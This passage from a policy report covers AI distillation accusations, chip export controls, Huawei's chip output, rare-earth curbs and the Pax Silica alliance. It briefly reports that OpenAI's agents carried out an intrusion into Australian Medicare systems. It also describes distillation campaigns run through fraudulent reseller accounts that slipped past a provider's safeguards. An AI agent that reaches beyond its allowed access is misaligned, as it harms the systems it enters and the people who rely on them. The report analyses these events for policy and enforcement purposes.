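| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request details matched public profiles of senior staff |
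| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools by agents | Request details and infrastructure; timing matched its public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore had to look for accounts that behaved alike. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. The requests were repetitive and concentrated on a few skills, such as writing out the reasoning behind an answer step by step.

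Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and the developers went through resellers, so grouping the accounts did not reveal who was using them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic used network addresses and other technical details of the requests to link a group of accounts to a developer. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. Anthropic says it now shares such evidence with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

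Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A warning that reaches other developers a week later would be of limited use against a customer that adapts this quickly.

### Doubts about the attribution

Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attribution, but outsiders cannot test it because the company published summaries rather than the underlying records. The evidence varies in strength. Requests traced to named researchers are fairly specific evidence, while a match with a product schedule could, on its own, be a coincidence. Resellers add a risk of error, since one of a reseller's many customers could be mistaken for another. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses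 Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. That interest is a reason to want confirmation from someone who doesn't compete with the accused companies, though it doesn't make Anthropic's evidence wrong. OpenAI's report to Congress supports part of the accusation against DeepSeek, but OpenAI is a competitor too.

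Even if the attribution is correct, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models gained from them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled its own R1 model into several smaller ones in January 2025. Anthropic attributes less than a fifth as many exchanges to DeepSeek (150,000) and about 16 times as many to MiniMax (13 million). These quantities could plausibly matter, especially for training specific skills, but nobody outside the three companies knows how many of the answers they used. Anthropic's claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is therefore much harder to verify than its count of accounts.

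The June executive order responded in general terms, making it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and telling the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Distillation differs from breaking into a computer because the customer gets answers from an AI service under false pretences. Prosecutors could still treat the fake accounts as fraud, but they would have trouble reaching defendants in China. American companies can act sooner by checking who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which resellers abused most often.

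### Competition law and secrecy

Rival companies that exchange information about customers risk breaking competition law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem, and the 2015 act expressly exempts it. The act covers distillation less clearly, because its definition of a cyber threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and Anthropic's accusation rests partly on violations of its terms. Congress could add model extraction to the definition.

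Even then, the exemption should cover sharing technical evidence but not a joint decision to refuse a customer. Each company would have to examine the evidence and decide for itself. Otherwise, a start-up that one developer wrongly suspected could lose access to every leading model at once.

The 2015 act's protections are also temporary. When Gold Eagle began, Congress had authorised them only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, and they had already lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. The article also noted that companies had received no guidance on how the clearinghouse would keep their submissions confidential. A permanent law and published rules would remove an obvious reason for companies to withhold information, at little cost to the government.

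Trade secrets make it harder to learn from the incident reports that companies send. In California, the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive versions with company secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). It must not identify companies, but so few companies build frontier models that a useful description of an incident could reveal which one was involved. Officials could agree with developers on a short list of facts to publish about every incident, such as what a model did and which safeguard failed, while keeping code and training methods secret.

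Classification also limits what agencies can tell developers. If an agency learns from an intercepted message that a foreign group plans to steal a model's weights, telling the developer everything could put the agency's source at risk. Agencies usually solve this by writing a second version of the warning that lists the signs to look for but not how the agency learned of them. The 2015 act directs agencies to share threat information this way where they can. Agencies can tell more to a developer's employees who have security clearances, but most of the engineers who would have to fix the problem do not have clearances.

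### Can a report be used against the company that sends it?

After OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion, the Australian government set up a task force to consider whether the company broke the law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the matter may be referred to the police. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. A company in the same position could conclude that silence is safer. Similarly, developers may now hesitate to publish warnings that officials could cite when excluding them from contracts.

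Complete immunity would go too far, because a developer could escape punishment for a reckless test by reporting it. American aviation offers narrower protection. Pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally does not penalise an inadvertent violation, but accidents and crimes are not protected. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 generally prevents regulators from punishing a company based on its report alone, but lets them use evidence they find elsewhere.

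The 2022 act's approach would help AI developers less than it would help most companies, because almost all the evidence about an agent is in the developer's own records. Investigators would need the power to demand those records after a report, or the protection would amount to immunity. Any protection would also have to require reporting by a short deadline. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of discovering what its agents had done, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Under a 72-hour rule, only the report to Hugging Face would have qualified.

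Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. In Congress, the revised FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, who also write that a business group has called for mandatory reports and liability rules. If lawmakers adopt both, they will have to decide whether people harmed by an AI model can use the developer's incident report as evidence in court. California may not require developers to report twice, because its Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal standard instead, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

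## How rivals and allies respond, and whether the controls work

Since the United States restricted sales of advanced chips in 2022, China has made its own chips, obtained restricted ones by other routes, bought ahead of further restrictions, and imposed controls in return. The United States has asked friendly governments to help enforce its rules, which costs some of them business.

China has obtained much of its computing power by evading the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled share at about a third, but its total excludes chips rented abroad. Including them would lower that share to about a quarter, closer to the institute's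 estimate of a fifth.

Chinese companies have also bought hardware before export controls took effect. Analysts believe that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million units of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. This memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. China can so far make very little of it.

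### Huawei's chips and their memory

Huawei, whose telecoms equipment the United States bars from government contracts, is also China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million. Converted into H100s of the same speed, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million:

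- Nvidia makes about 3.9 times as many chips (5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million).
- Its average chip equals 3.9 H100s and Huawei's equals 0.59, so Nvidia's is about 6.6 times as powerful.
- Together, 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26, which puts Huawei's output just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI reached the figure of 1.5 million by asking how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
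|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign memory stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the year's chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing an advanced type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

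If it used only Chinese memory, Huawei would produce about a two-hundredth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte (73 × 2.7 ≈ 200). By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage should fall to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte should rise to 9 times as its chips improve, leaving a gap of about a hundred times. Huawei's processors improve more slowly because their manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI calculates that even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

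Other estimates are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed that Huawei would make more chips than any public estimate suggested, and still found that their combined computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. In testimony in June 2026, Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI compute as the United States that year.

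These comparisons use arithmetic speed, so they leave out Huawei's less mature software, which weakens its position, and its skill at linking many weak chips into one system, which strengthens it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more optimistic. United Daily News' *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* reports that he told investors Chinese chips were only two years behind and that the main problem, factory capacity, should ease considerably within about five years. His company depends on those chips, so he has reason to be well informed about them and also to sound confident.

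China's replacement of foreign AI chips looks more successful when measured by market share than by output. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Nvidia's exit from the market would account for part of that increase, and Chinese developers could still have far less compute than American ones.

Chinese chips are better at running models than at training them. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, and Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 to customers within hours of its release in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. But when DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

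### Why China turns Nvidia away

In July 2025 the Trump administration again allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and provide documents. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

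By November 2025, Beijing had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. When Washington approved sales of the more powerful H200, Chinese customs officials received orders to keep it out, according to a Reuters report cited in Exame's *Produção de chips trava ambição da China em IA* (2026). That helps explain why the licences described earlier had led to no shipments by May. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the chip shortage gets worse.

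The security concern has some basis, since China cannot fully inspect a foreign chip, and American officials made a similar argument about Kaspersky and Huawei. But Beijing also wants customers for its own chipmakers. United Daily News, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says Chinese officials raised security doubts in public while privately telling companies to stop buying from Nvidia. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly called large AI users that refused domestic chips traitors. He and other officials had taken offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology.

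### Rare earths

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electric cars, wind turbines, missile guidance and advanced chips. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent and refined 91 per cent of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

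China first used minerals against the United States in this dispute in December 2024, when it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

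The rules of October 2025 went much further. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths accounted for more than 0.1 per cent of its value, or if the producer had used Chinese technology to mine or process them. They also barred licences for foreign military users, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* explains. The rules resemble the American regulations that cover chips made in Taiwan with US technology. China's Commerce Ministry cited national security, saying that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users.

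Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended its October export controls. In return, the United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule that would have extended Entity List export restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

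| Chinese control | Position |
|---|---|
| December 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need ordinary licences and cannot sell to the US military |
| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | Not part of the suspension |
| October 2025: wider rare-earth rules, including those for foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also ends |

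American officials complain that China has not supplied all the minerals it promised. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that Beijing said it would take "necessary steps" to protect its interests after the November rule on remote access, and that Leah Fahy of Capital Economics thought these might include tighter mineral controls. Eight days after Commerce announced the rule, China instead extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, but only for two months, which preserved the threat for the next round of talks.

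China can also pressure companies that follow American rules. Okun and Viterale note in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that China's Commerce Ministry warned in May 2025 that applying US restrictions on Huawei chips could violate the country's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If Beijing took the same view of the November rule, a Malaysian data centre that dropped a Chinese customer to keep its supply of Nvidia chips could face penalties in China.

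### Pax Silica

The main American project for organising allies is Pax Silica, a group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to make technology supply chains less dependent on unreliable countries. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the group's San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

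The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, defines two things that the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, networks, energy systems and digital platforms that AI supply chains need. The declaration proposes five working groups:

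- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation across the supply chain;
- "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The declaration requires no particular safeguard against technology theft and sets no deadline. It calls protection a "shared endeavor" and reaffirms cooperation on enforcement, which is weaker than the commitment to stronger safeguards that Business Today reported. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, said the declaration would help members share information on where supply chains need diversifying. The text creates no procedure for this, although the working groups could add one.

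The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, are two of the most important places for chips. Both take part in Pax Silica, but neither signed the AI supply-chain agreement when the US and nine partners did. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though Bean is still optimistic about its prospects. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's paraphrase of its spokesperson in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

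### Singapore and Malaysia

The day after Singapore signed the declaration, the Commerce Department named it one of the five countries subject to the new licence requirement for advanced chips. The requirement largely exempts American companies.

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against companies that use Singapore to get around them. Its police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. The home affairs ministry says that American agencies gave it little help despite repeated requests, according to Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*. Such help matters for enforcement because each government holds evidence that the other needs.

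After the November rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks and said his government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore used their chips. That assurance covers only chips used in Singapore. The country accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the rest never physically enter the country, so inspecting its data centres would not reveal where they went.

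Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025. In November 2026 it told data-centre operators not to host or serve companies on the US Entity List. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview carried in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

Malaysia has a lot of business at stake. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, or about 35 per cent, of the RM350.4 billion of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. In its worst case, with operations disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction postponed, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the restrictions could reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. That would be a small loss for an economy growing at about 5 per cent a year, but a severe one for operators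 that built data centres for Chinese customers.

Some of the cost comes from not knowing when chips will arrive. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that lenders wait until a borrower can give them a date. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider avoid much of this problem. The rule therefore helps American providers compete against local ones, which may make allied governments doubt that security is its only purpose.

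Fahy expects Congress to use the annual defence act to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment that allied countries export to China. The cost would fall mainly on companies outside the United States, such as ASML.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score and measures how long open models take to match a closed model's score. The UK AI Security Institute used cyber tasks and put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier.

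These figures measure different things. Epoch AI's figure compares open models with closed ones. Most leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. The British figure is based on two models in one field. Both figures also depend on which models testers count. American developers sometimes keep their strongest models from the public for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so a comparison of public releases can understate the American lead.

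More recent comparisons suggest a somewhat wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model now scores 47 and the best American model 65, but the company recently changed its method, which may explain part of the difference from earlier scores.

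A lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. If American developers start improving their models twice as fast and Chinese developers stay six months behind, the difference between their models will double.

### Shortages at Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers said they were short of compute well before the November rule. In mid-2025 Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 model was very slow for users. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that chip controls had hampered running models more than training them. Publishing the weights partly solved this, because foreign companies with Nvidia chips could run the models for customers.

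In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* reports that he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. It also cites UBS analysts' estimate that China's leading internet companies invested about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American counterparts did.

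Tencent's president said the November rule would slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models. Moonshot trains mostly on rented foreign chips. If it loses them all, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, according to people familiar with the company quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe.

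Another developer, Z.ai, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The new rule can explain little of that delay because it only took effect on 19 November. One source partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation affects the later stages of training, and so updates to existing models, while losing compute mainly affects the long initial runs behind a new flagship.

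Most of this evidence comes from company insiders, some of them anonymous. When talking to investors, a laboratory could also blame American restrictions for delays that have other causes. Still, Moonshot's account fits its known dependence on foreign data centres. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a Chinese education company says the restrictions matter much less to companies that build products on existing models, since few of them train their own.

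### What would show that a control worked?

The measured gap between Chinese and American models alone cannot show how much the controls have slowed China, because it doesn't reveal how large the gap would have been without them. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind. The controls have added four months if the gap would otherwise have been two months, but nothing if it would have been six months anyway because Chinese companies invest less. The gap also reflects distillation, better training methods and Beijing's refusal of chips that Washington was willing to sell.

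A better test would compare developers that a rule affects to different degrees, before and after it takes effect. Suppose the time between Moonshot's releases grows from six months to 12, while for a similar developer with enough chips of its own it grows from six months to eight:

(12 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 4 months

The second developer's two extra months are assumed to come from causes that affect both developers, such as stronger safeguards against distillation. Subtracting them from Moonshot's extra months leaves four, which is an estimate of the rule's effect on Moonshot.

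The figures are invented, and a real comparison would be less tidy. Developers that lose foreign chips will bid for Chinese ones, which makes compute scarcer for the second company too and hides part of the rule's effect. If Moonshot had relied more on distillation, the calculation would wrongly attribute some of that loss to the rule. China also has only a few large laboratories, so one failed training run could change the result. Researchers could reduce these problems by recording how much compute each laboratory has and how it uses it, since the rule directly changes these.

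On the evidence so far, the controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, and the November rule will probably delay some large models. But nobody has shown how many months the controls have added to the overall gap since 2022.

### Does using a chokepoint wear it out?

Farrell and Newman noted that states look for alternatives when another country exploits its hold on a network. Every new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, even when its chips are worse. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips more attractive to the next customer. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 95 per cent to about zero, so the United States has less to withhold. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute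 Landscape* (2025) adds that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese laboratories have published.

A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis from before the November rule applied similar reasoning to rented chips. It suggested that leaving foreign cloud access open let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved American market share and allowed Washington to threaten to cut off access later. The United States gets none of these benefits from a customer that has moved to Huawei's chips in China.

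Supporters of controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and blocked the H200 when Washington offered it, so more sales would not have stopped the effort. Beijing might have pursued it less urgently, though, if it had trusted American supply. Supporters also argue that substitution will not help China soon. If Epoch AI's projections are right, Huawei will still be far behind in 2030, and several generations of models will have appeared by then.

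The value of that delay depends on how others use it. If an open-weight Chinese model comparable to Mythos arrives after eight months instead of four, the defenders Anthropic gave early access to have twice as long to repair their software, but the extra months are much less useful if nobody makes the repairs.

The risk that using a chokepoint will push the target to find substitutes also differs along the supply chain. Huawei's chips can already replace some of Nvidia's, at least for running models. Replacing ASML's most advanced machines would take China at least ten years, according to analysts cited in United Daily News, and the most pessimistic say 50. The case for restraint in using controls is therefore stronger for chips than for the machines that make them. China faces the same problem with rare earths, since its threats to cut off supply are one reason the members of Pax Silica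 are looking for other sources.
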